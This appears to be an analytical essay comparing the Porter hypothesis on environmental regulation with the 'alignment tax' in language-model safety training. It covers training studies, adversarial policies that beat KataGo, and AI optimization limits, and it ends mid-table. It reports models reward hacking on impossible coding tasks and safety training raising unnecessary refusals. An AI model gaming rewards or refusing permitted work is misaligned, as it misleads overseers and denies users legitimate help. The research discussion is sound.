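Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether constraints can help firms that search imperfectly for profit. The business scholar Michael Porter proposed that strict environmental rules can make the firms they regulate more profitable. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) begin by accepting the equivalent of the subset argument, that regulation inevitably raises costs if technology, products and customers' needs are fixed and firms have already minimized their costs.

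Porter and van der Linde argue that real firms overlook profitable changes because managers have limited attention, incomplete information and employees whose incentives differ from the company's. They cite Green Lights, a programme in which firms promised to review their use of electricity and the US Environmental Protection Agency advised them on saving it. Nearly 80 per cent of the lighting upgrades that firms reported paid for themselves within two years.

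That is good evidence that firms miss profitable options, but weaker evidence for regulation, because Green Lights was voluntary and helped firms through advice and persuasion, without banning anything. Similarly, only some of the six purposes that Porter and van der Linde see for environmental regulation involve removing options. Rules can point to likely waste, make firms collect information, reduce uncertainty about whether green investments will pay, put pressure on managers, stop rivals from gaining by delay, and protect the environment where innovation doesn't cover the cost. Porter and van der Linde's example of information gathering is a law that required more than 20,000 factories to report their releases of about 320 toxic chemicals, which sometimes led plants to cut pollution without being ordered to.

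Their company cases come closer to a true constraint. When regulators required Dow Chemical to close certain wastewater ponds, the company redesigned its process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which its scientists at first thought impossible. The replacement was cheaper to use and improved the average quality of the boards. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker facing closure for breaking its discharge permits, spent $220,000 on a system that recycled its water and saved more than $115,000 a year. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000.

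In each case the better process was available in principle before the rule, but the firm hadn't found it or hadn't tried. Porter and van der Linde add that strict rules may cost less than lax ones, because a firm can satisfy a lax rule by fitting a filter to the end of a pipe but has to reconsider the whole process to satisfy a strict one. In the k-draw model, this means the constraint also increases k. A manager who would have looked at one design now looks at ten, which raises the expected score even if the permitted policies are no better than the rest.

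### The reply and the later evidence

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that such successes are special cases and that the savings are tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. According to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, they put American spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and the estimated offsetting savings at less than $2 billion. They also contacted Dow and three other firms from Porter and van der Linde's list. Officials at all four said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to the company, despite savings in some instances.

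Palmer and colleagues also objected to the choice of cases. Regulation applies to hundreds of thousands of American firms, so some are bound to have benefited. If one firm in a thousand did, 200,000 regulated firms would include 200 success stories. The $2 billion estimate may well be too low, since a firm might not record a better product as a saving on pollution control. But even savings ten times as large would have covered only about a fifth of the cost.

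Critics of Porter and van der Linde also asked why regulators would know more about profitable opportunities than managers do. Ambec and Barla (2006), in *Can Environmental Regulations be Good for Business?*, review models in which the regulator doesn't need to know more. In one, a manager procrastinates. Suppose an investment costs 80 and returns 100 a year later. When planning ahead, the manager values the return at 95 and intends to invest. When the time comes, the manager discounts anything that isn't immediate by a further fifth, values the return at only 76, and puts the investment off for another year. If a rule forces the manager to invest, the manager gains 15 by their own long-term standard.

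In other models, managers avoid risky research that would pay off on average, or no firm wants to be the first to pay for learning a new technology that would benefit them all. Ambec and Barla conclude that regulation can raise profits only if firms don't maximize profit or the market has a second flaw besides pollution. The rule then has to reduce that flaw enough to cover its cost, and a rule designed to reduce pollution will do so only in particular conditions.

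The evidence they review is mostly unfavourable. Across US manufacturing, a 1 per cent rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15 per cent rise in research spending but no clear rise in patents. Most studies found that regulation lowered productivity, and one estimated that limits on sulphur dioxide slowed productivity growth in the 1970s by as much as 43 per cent at American electric utilities. These measures are somewhat unfair to regulation because they include the cost of cleaner production but not the benefit of cleaner air.

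There were exceptions. Oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive than other American refineries after strict air rules took effect. In Mexican food processing, a 10 per cent increase in regulatory pressure was associated with 2.8 per cent higher productivity growth. But regulation reduced the Mexican firms' profits, so a gain in productivity doesn't establish Porter's claim about profit.

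Later findings are mixed, partly because studies test different claims. The weak version of the Porter hypothesis holds that regulation stimulates innovation, and the strong version holds that the innovation more than repays the cost of regulation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined results from 58 papers and found that regulation generally increases green innovation, which supports the weak version. Cohen and Tubb (2018) gathered more than 2,000 estimates of regulation's effect on productivity and competitiveness from 103 publications and found that they varied considerably in sign and statistical significance. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) reports support for both versions, but it measures success by innovation and exports, and a country's exports can grow while many of its regulated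 firms earn less.

The effect also depends on the type of rule. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, find that environmental taxes raise productivity and research spending in developed economies but have limited effects in developing ones. A tax makes pollution more expensive but leaves every option open, so it changes a firm's objective more than it restricts the firm's choices. Direct rules such as emission limits are closer to a safety constraint. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, cites two studies in which stricter non-market policies were associated with more green patents, while market-based policies were associated with no clear change or fewer patents. More patents don't necessarily mean more profit, however, since a firm can lose money on a cleaner process it has patented.

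## What training experiments show, and against which baseline

Safety training can raise a language model's score, but by less than the same amount of other training would. The alignment tax is then negative when measured against the starting model and positive when measured against a model given the other training. Experiments have found both gains and losses, but they are hard to compare because they use different baselines.

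### One training step and two baselines

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, treats safety training as a single step of length at most B, and uses α for the angle between the safety direction and a given capability direction. A step of length B improves safety by B cos φ, where φ is the angle between the step and the safety direction. The same formula gives the improvement in the capability when φ is measured from the capability direction.

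A pure safety step therefore raises safety by B and changes capability by B cos α, while a pure capability step raises capability by B. When α is 60 degrees, cos α is one half, so the safety step raises capability half as much as the capability step does.

| Angle between safety and capability | Capability change from a pure safety step | Tax against the starting model | Tax against the best capability step |
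|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | B | −B | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5B | −0.5B | 0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | B |
| 120° | −0.5B | 0.5B | 1.5B |

The tax against the best capability step can't be negative, by the subset argument, because a developer who cared only about capability could also have taken the safety step. The tax against the starting model is negative at any angle below 90 degrees. A negative tax there is evidence that safety and capability improve in similar directions, but it doesn't show that aiming for safety is the best way to gain capability.

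A developer can also pursue both aims at once. At 60 degrees, a step halfway between the two directions lies 30 degrees from each, so it achieves about 87 per cent of the maximum gain in both. Young derives the largest safety gain ΔS available for each capability change ΔC:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

At 60 degrees, the largest safety gain rises from 0.87B to B as the capability gain rises from zero to 0.5B, then falls to 0.5B as the capability gain rises to B. A developer who has reached only the first part of this curve may conclude that safety and capability don't conflict.

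Young's "Negative tax" corollary concerns how a capability gain can add to safety. The developer first chooses a capability gain and then uses the rest of the step for safety. If the capability part of the step also points partly towards safety, the total safety gain is larger than the rest of the step would have produced alone. Stated this way, the result is almost automatic, because it compares a sum with one of its parts. A comparison with a developer who holds capability fixed is more informative. At 60 degrees, that developer gains 0.87B of safety, and one who also aims for any capability gain between zero and 0.87B gains more safety. The corollary doesn't imply that pursuing safety produces more capability than pursuing capability directly.

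The model also fails for an optimizer that has already reached maximum capability. Young defines the capability direction as the gradient of a capability measure (the direction of steepest improvement) divided by the gradient's length. At a smooth maximum the gradient is zero, so the capability direction is undefined. Young doesn't discuss this case. Any small step from the maximum lowers capability or leaves it unchanged, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length, so halving the step cuts the loss to about a quarter.

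Current language models are far from such a peak on most tests. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, a skill only loosely related to its score on a mathematics exam, so many kinds of further training can raise that score. Young's model also assumes a small step. The paper reports no new experiments and presents earlier findings as illustrations of the geometry, not as evidence for it.

### Early results on both sides

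The first large experiments compared models before and after RLHF. According to Young, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported slightly worse performance on standard language tasks after training. In the same year, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless training improved the performance of larger models. Both kinds of training also rewarded helpfulness, so neither comparison isolates the effect of prohibitions.

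*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax. They found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Of the remedies they tried, the best trade-off came from model merging, which averages the weights of the models from before and after RLHF. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which is too strong given Anthropic's result.

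### OpenAI's process-supervision claim

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that rewarding each correct step of a solution (process supervision) worked better than rewarding only a correct final answer (outcome supervision). OpenAI also explicitly claimed that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain".

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A second model, the grader, chose one solution per problem, and the researchers counted how many chosen solutions reached the right answer. They trained one grader with process supervision and another with outcome supervision, and also tried taking the most common answer.

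| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process-supervised grader | 78.2% |
| Outcome-supervised grader | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The two graders learned from different data. For the process-supervised grader, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, many of which the researchers chose because they were wrong but looked convincing. The outcome-supervised grader learned from a set about ten times as large, with solutions chosen at random. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues also trained small graders on identical solutions, with labels from their large process-supervised grader. Process supervision gave better results at every training set size they tried.

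They attribute the gain to more precise feedback. When a solution is correct, the grader learns from either method that every step is right. When it is wrong, outcome supervision shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while process supervision also shows where the first one is. An ideal learner can't do worse with this extra information, since it could ignore it. The result therefore depends on the constraint adding information, which the subset argument's fourth premise rules out.

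The baseline also leaves out the cost of labeling the steps. A computer can check a final answer against an answer key, but people have to label the steps. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision gave similar final accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think this is because a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore get little or no advantage from process supervision, even though it performs better on the same solutions. In Leike's terms, process supervision can have a negative performance tax and a positive development tax.

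A more basic objection is that the experiment didn't test safety. OpenAI argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. That is reasonable, but the experiment measured only correct answers, not whether any model became more honest or harder to misuse. The researchers also didn't use the graders to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that a method with attractive safety properties can improve accuracy in mathematics, but not that making a model safer improved it.

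### Usefulness and restrictions in one package

Supporters of a negative alignment tax also point to GPT-4. The released version is better behaved and much more useful than GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. They argue that if safety reduced capability, the released version should be weaker.

But the assistant training did at least two things. It taught the model to answer questions, which made it more useful and probably more dangerous. It also taught the model to refuse some requests, which made it less dangerous and perhaps slightly less useful. The training as a whole can make the model much more useful even if the refusals made it less so.

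Suppose a base model completes 40 per cent of its tasks. Helpfulness training raises this to 70 per cent, and refusal training then lowers it to 68 per cent. The tax, or drop in completion rate, is −28 points against the base model and 2 points against the model with helpfulness training alone. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures whether the refusal training helped.

Another weakness of the comparison with GPT-4-base is that the usefulness and alignment scores partly measure the same failure, since a model that ignores its user's instructions does badly on both. A base model might also give a few brilliant answers and many useless ones. Assistant training could then greatly improve its average answer while making its best answers worse, and a test that allows one attempt per question would show only the improvement.

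Most safety methods are packages of this kind, and the best experiments hold some of the parts fixed.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

In a study that OpenAI published in June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same total amount of training. They replaced 5 per cent of the baseline's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that reward beneficial behaviour.

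A language model generated the new conversations from descriptions of fifteen traits and twelve subject areas. The traits include truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). A conversation might call for correcting an unsupported medical claim or installing risky firmware in stages. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. The researchers tried to create cases where neither blanket refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough.

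The training worked as a safety method. The average score on seven of the traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607 in conversations held out of training. The trained version also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 separately designed evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Statistically significant changes included 30 improvements and three declines. The average improvement was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that drew on real user traffic.

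The trained version also scored higher on all four tests of capability and instruction following.

| Test | Baseline | Beneficial-trait training | Difference in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
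| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, but those in mathematics and instruction following are not. Jagadeesh and colleagues cautiously conclude from these results that the alignment gains didn't require sacrificing capability.

The equal-computation baseline makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison with a raw model, but displacing 5 per cent of the data may lower performance very little. If a test score rises by 5 points each time the amount of training data doubles, losing 5 per cent of the data lowers it by only about 0.4 points, so the new conversations would need to be only slightly useful to make up the difference.

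The improvement on SWE-Bench Pro is still surprisingly large, a 30 per cent relative increase over the baseline after a change to one twentieth of the data. The study describes one model of each kind, and its error bars reflect variation between test questions or answers. Training runs on the same data can also end at different scores, so repeating the experiment with several runs of each kind would make the result considerably more convincing.

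### What the controls separate

To find out whether the conversations or the rewards produced the alignment gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same 5 per cent of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations of alignment, health and mental health, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. This is good evidence that the rewards mattered for those evaluations.

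The study doesn't report how the third model performed on GPQA, SWE-Bench Pro, HMMT or instruction following.

| Model | Conversations in the last 5 per cent | Reward on those conversations | Alignment and health results | Capability results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard | Standard | Reported | Reported |
| Helpfulness control | New | General helpfulness | Reported | Not reported |
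| Beneficial-trait model | New | Beneficial traits | Reported | Reported |

None of the reported controls therefore shows whether the capability gains came from the rewards or the data. The conversations would explain the gain of about 7 points on SWE-Bench Pro if the helpfulness control had gained as much, and the beneficial-trait rewards would explain it if that control had gained nothing.

The conversations are a plausible source of the gains. Their subjects include mathematics and formal reasoning, scientific research, and engineering work such as debugging, all close to what the capability tests cover. To check for such overlap, the researchers trained two more models, one without health or science conversations and one with only health conversations. Both improved on alignment or health evaluations outside the subjects of their new conversations. But the capability results are for the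 model trained on all twelve subjects.

The rewards, rather than any prohibition, could also have improved capability. One trait, "dense usefulness", requires the model to give short answers with a lot of practical value. "Controlled exploration" involves trying substantially different approaches and then settling on one. Another trait rewards a model for making its assumptions and self-corrections visible. A developer with no interest in safety could reasonably reward all of these. The best capability-only baseline might therefore include part of the beneficial-trait data, but the study doesn't test such a baseline.

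Less cheating could explain some of the software result, if the reward for honest work corrected a faulty proxy in the standard training. The evidence is mixed. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.145 to 0.364 in cases where neither model refused. In a separate measurement on impossible coding tasks, the two models misbehaved at nearly the same rate, 49.7 and 47.3 per cent.

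The new training also made the model refuse more often. The refusal rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations and from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't account for most of the alignment gains, because the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that both models answered. But an unnecessary refusal lowers performance, and the four capability tests don't measure how often everyday users get one.

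A small improvement in answers could compensate for these refusals. The baseline refuses 1.5 per cent of everyday requests. If it succeeds on 60 per cent of the rest, it succeeds on 0.985 × 60, or 59.1 per cent, of all everyday requests. A model that refuses 2.7 per cent matches this if it succeeds on 60.7 per cent of the requests it answers. This calculation counts every refusal as a failure and gives all requests equal weight. For a hospital that needs an urgent answer, the extra refusals may matter much more than they do in this average.

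For one result, the study uses a different baseline, a model that had none of the additional reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their alignment scores fell. On three broad alignment evaluations, the beneficial-trait model lost 0.10 on average, while the comparison model lost 0.36. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, so we can't be confident that the beneficial traits caused the difference.

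### Losses from alignment pretraining

Other experiments have found that safety training reduces capability. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave better if their initial training text includes descriptions of well-behaved AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and added artificial documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

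The researchers then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. On questions related to the added documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with those documents did so 9 per cent of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent. The difference persisted after all the models received the same assistant training. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent.

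Capability fell by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests. The table gives the results for four of the tests and the average of all seven.

| When the model saw the documents | General knowledge (MMLU) | Easy science (ARC) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout training | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
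| In roughly the last tenth | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but some of the losses behind the averages are substantial. The model that saw the documents throughout lost 11 points each on easy science questions and physical common sense. General knowledge fell by 6 points in both models that saw the documents late, although Tice and colleagues describe it as largely unchanged.

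It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from safety. Training each model was too expensive to repeat, so Tice and colleagues couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance. The model that saw the documents throughout training also saw its training text in a reshuffled order. The creators of the ordinary text had tuned it for several of these same tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. The researchers also trained a model on a similar quantity of documents about badly behaved AI systems, which could help separate the effect of the documents' message from the effect of adding artificial text, but their main capability comparison leaves that model out.

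The ordinary model also had slightly less training, because the researchers added the documents to the existing text without removing any of it. The drop in performance would probably be slightly larger against a baseline with 1 per cent more ordinary text. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the stricter method and found gains, so the treatment of computation alone can't explain the difference between the two studies. The models also differ greatly in size, and one study rewarded good answers while the other trained its model on stories about well-behaved machines.

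### Safety training after reasoning training

Reasoning models, which rely on long chains of thought, seem especially vulnerable to performance losses from safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) studied models that were first trained to reason and then given safety training. The first stage made the models better at reasoning but less safe. The second restored much of the safety but reduced accuracy on three reasoning tests.

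One experiment compared two sets of safety training data. SafeChain contains reasoning about safety produced by another reasoning model, while DirectRefusal teaches the model to refuse directly. DirectRefusal made models safer than SafeChain did, but it also reduced their reasoning accuracy more. Because the resulting models weren't equally safe, the comparison doesn't meet Canale's condition of a fixed safety target and can't show which method would reduce accuracy less at the same level of safety.

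Losses of this kind may also come from forgetting. A model that spends its last stage of training on short refusals gets no practice at long chains of reasoning, and it might lose some of that skill even if it trained on harmless small talk instead. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the loss, including a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept 95 per cent of the data ordinary, which gave their model continual practice and may partly explain why its capability scores didn't fall.

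An experiment could test this by training one copy of a reasoning model on safety data and another on the same amount of harmless conversation, with answers of similar length. If both copies lost 5 points in reasoning, the prohibition itself would not have caused the loss. Losses against the starting model are no easier to interpret than gains, because both include effects unrelated to removing unsafe options.

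*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, so there is no tax if performance stays the same or improves. Suppose a reasoning model scores 70 both before and after safety training. There is no tax by this definition, but if the same computation spent on more reasoning practice would have raised the score to 74, a developer who chose safety training instead gave up 4 points.

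### Steps that leave capabilities alone

Some methods try to avoid a loss of performance by restricting the training instead of the finished model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) first record how a model represents ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and code. They then let safety training change the model only in ways that leave its processing of those representations the same.

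Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a table of numbers W. If K is the input that ordinary questions produce, the layer's output is WK. Safety training adds a change Δ, so the output becomes

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK.

The method removes the part of Δ that would affect K, so ΔK is zero and the output doesn't change. It is named after the null space, the set of changes for which ΔK is zero. In practice the condition holds only approximately, and only for questions that resemble the recorded sample.

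Niu and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both already trained as assistants. The table below shows the results for Llama 3. Lower scores are better in the first column, and higher scores are better in the other two.

| Training | Success of harmful requests (HarmBench) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Instruction following (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
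| None | 7.5% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Null-space method | 0.2% | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 78.3% | 97.2% |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7% | 62.6% | 93.6% |
| SafeRLHF | 41.3% | 51.7% | 52.6% |

The null-space method made the model much safer and changed most capability scores by less than a point. The largest fall was 2.9 points, in instruction following, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 2.67 per cent. On Qwen 2.5, the score on an olympiad mathematics test rose by 1.2 points and no score fell noticeably.

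BFPO improved both safety and mathematics, so its tax against the starting model is negative on this test. It used general training data as well as safety data, whereas the null-space method used only safety data. This fits the view that the gains come from training on helpfulness, but such training isn't sufficient. When Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 only on helpfulness preferences, with the same basic technique as in the DPO row, the model became much less safe and its mathematics score fell to 60.0 per cent.

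In Young's geometry, whether to keep safety training from affecting capability depends on the angle between the safety and capability directions. At 120 degrees, a pure safety step lowers capability by 0.5B. A step at right angles to the capability direction avoids that loss and still achieves 87 per cent of the safety gain. At 60 degrees, restricting training to the right-angle step is a mistake, because the pure safety step would raise safety by the full B and capability by 0.5B.

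Strengthening the protection also involves a trade-off. When Niu and colleagues recorded more ordinary questions, the model kept more of its capabilities but became less safe, because fewer changes satisfied the condition. Similarly, standard reinforcement learning made the model safe but damaged its capabilities when there was no penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, it preserved capabilities but improved safety much less.

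Young expects part of the overlap between safety and capability to shrink as models grow, because larger models have more dimensions and the squared overlap between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. Forty capabilities with no real connection to safety would therefore produce a tax rate of about 0.01 in 4,000 dimensions and about 0.005 in 8,000. The rate wouldn't fall if the number of unrelated capabilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions.

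Other overlaps should remain at any model size because the skills are shared. A persuasive writer and a manipulative one both need to predict what readers believe and how they will respond. Young predicts that the overlap will persist for persuasive writing and chemistry, and shrink for arithmetic and translation. Researchers could check this by measuring the overlap for each task across a family of models of increasing size. They would also need to measure whether capability rises or falls, since Young's tax rate doesn't indicate which.

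## Whether systems beyond human level are close to ideal optimizers

A constraint can raise a limited optimizer's score by at most the gap between that score and the best attainable one. This gap can remain after an AI system outperforms people, because the system can do so without finding the best policy, as the limited route planner does when it beats the driver with no map. How far human performance falls below the optimum varies greatly by task. A careful adult plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. At tasks people do poorly, a machine can beat everyone and still score far below the optimum.

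### Code that runs 52 times faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while ensuring that it still passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

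Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, so code with a 4-fold speed-up runs at no more than 4/52, or about 8 per cent, of the best attainable speed. Human level was therefore far below the optimum on this task, although the researcher might have got further with more time. We can't calculate a similar limit for Mythos Preview, because nobody knows the largest possible speed-up. The model reached 87 per cent of the best speed if the maximum is 60-fold, but only about 10 per cent if it is 500-fold.

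How close the model is to ideal also depends on the objective. Code that is 52 times faster takes 1.9 per cent of the original time, so a developer who wants to save time can save at most another 1.9 per cent of the original time. A developer who wants to fit as many training runs as possible into a day might still double the number or multiply it by ten. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the figure of 52, which depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

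In another project, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0 per cent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation.

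That result looks close to optimal, although 100 per cent is only a reference point, not a proven maximum. But it didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. Although the agents had nearly reached the top of the measured scale, they still had plenty of room to improve on the problem it represented.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself. It can search ahead before each move, and its programmers measure the amount of search in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

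| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that the Go program KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Training an adversary to play against it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

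The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert among the researchers learned this strategy from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

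A perfect Go player doesn't need to know its opponent. If the players take each colour equally often, nobody can beat a perfect player in more than half of the games, because at least one colour can always secure a draw or better. KataGo learned to beat copies of itself, which would excuse a merely strong player for losing to a strange opponent, but not a perfect one. Amateurs also beat this adversary, so policies that beat it exist.

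The same study reports a case in which a strict constraint helped a strong program. A Go game ends when both players pass. An earlier adversary had won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the outcome. With this rule, which only removed options, KataGo won all of its next 1,000 games against that adversary.

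The rule may have slightly weakened KataGo in ordinary play. The restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. KataGo without search is only about as strong as a top-100 European player, so the system that gained from the rule was not superhuman. The rule helped because the researchers had seen the trick and KataGo hadn't learned to avoid it, so it would not have helped a perfect player.

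### Later defences

The ring is harder to defend against because no simple ban prevents it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

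Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. After each round, KataGo won nearly all its games against the adversaries it had already met, provided it searched a little, but new adversaries still beat it.

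| Defence | KataGo's search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 visits | 42% |

The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the program it beat. For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network design with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The transformer-based program also lost to ring attacks, so the original design can't be the only cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only against its equal gains little by exploring unusual positions.

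The defences did make attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched deeply, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical to find. But the variations that defeated each defended version look almost alike to people, who can handle all of them easily. Training on many examples had not taught KataGo the general idea.

These experiments measure KataGo's worst games, and its shortfall in ordinary games may be tiny. If rings decided one ordinary game in 10,000, a perfect defence against them would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Against an opponent who creates a ring in every game, the same defence could raise it from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Constraints on a superhuman system are therefore most likely to improve its performance where someone is looking for its mistakes, or where a rare mistake would do extreme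 damage.

Any claim that other superhuman systems have similar gaps is an inference. Tseng and colleagues argue that the gaps should be especially easy to remove in Go, because programs play far better than people and an opponent can only make legal moves. A system that reads email, writes code and talks to strangers can encounter far more unusual inputs.

### Why no physical system can search everything

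Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. A machine that examined 10⁵⁰ positions a second for 10²⁰ seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe, would cover one in 10¹⁰² of them. Policy sets are larger still. A system that meets only 1,000 different situations, with two options in each, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰¹.

A large set of possible policies doesn't by itself make the best one hard to find. Navigation software finds the shortest path across a city without listing every path, because any shortest path to a junction extends a shortest path to a neighbouring junction. The argument against ideal optimizers applies only to problems without such shortcuts. Many problems have no fast general method unless P = NP, but that result concerns the hardest cases, and the cases a system meets may be easier.

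A system may also get close to the best score without searching much of the set. If it draws a million policies at random, the best of them ranks on average in about the top millionth, whether the set has a trillion members or 10³⁰¹. But a high rank doesn't guarantee a score near the maximum. Suppose one policy in a billion scores 1,000 and the rest score between 0 and 100. A million draws will include a policy that scores 1,000 about one time in a thousand, and otherwise the best score will be just under 100.

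Complexity is therefore a good reason to doubt that any physical system will be exactly ideal in a rich environment, but we can't use it to tell whether the shortfall will be 0.1 per cent or 90 per cent. The shortfall has to be measured against the best attainable score, which is usually unknown.

### AlphaGo Zero and human games

Even a system that falls far short of ideal may gain nothing from human guidance that doesn't address its errors. The clearest measurements again come from Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started from random play and used no human games.

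Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network suggested. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts.

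| Training time of AlphaGo Zero | Result |
|---|---|
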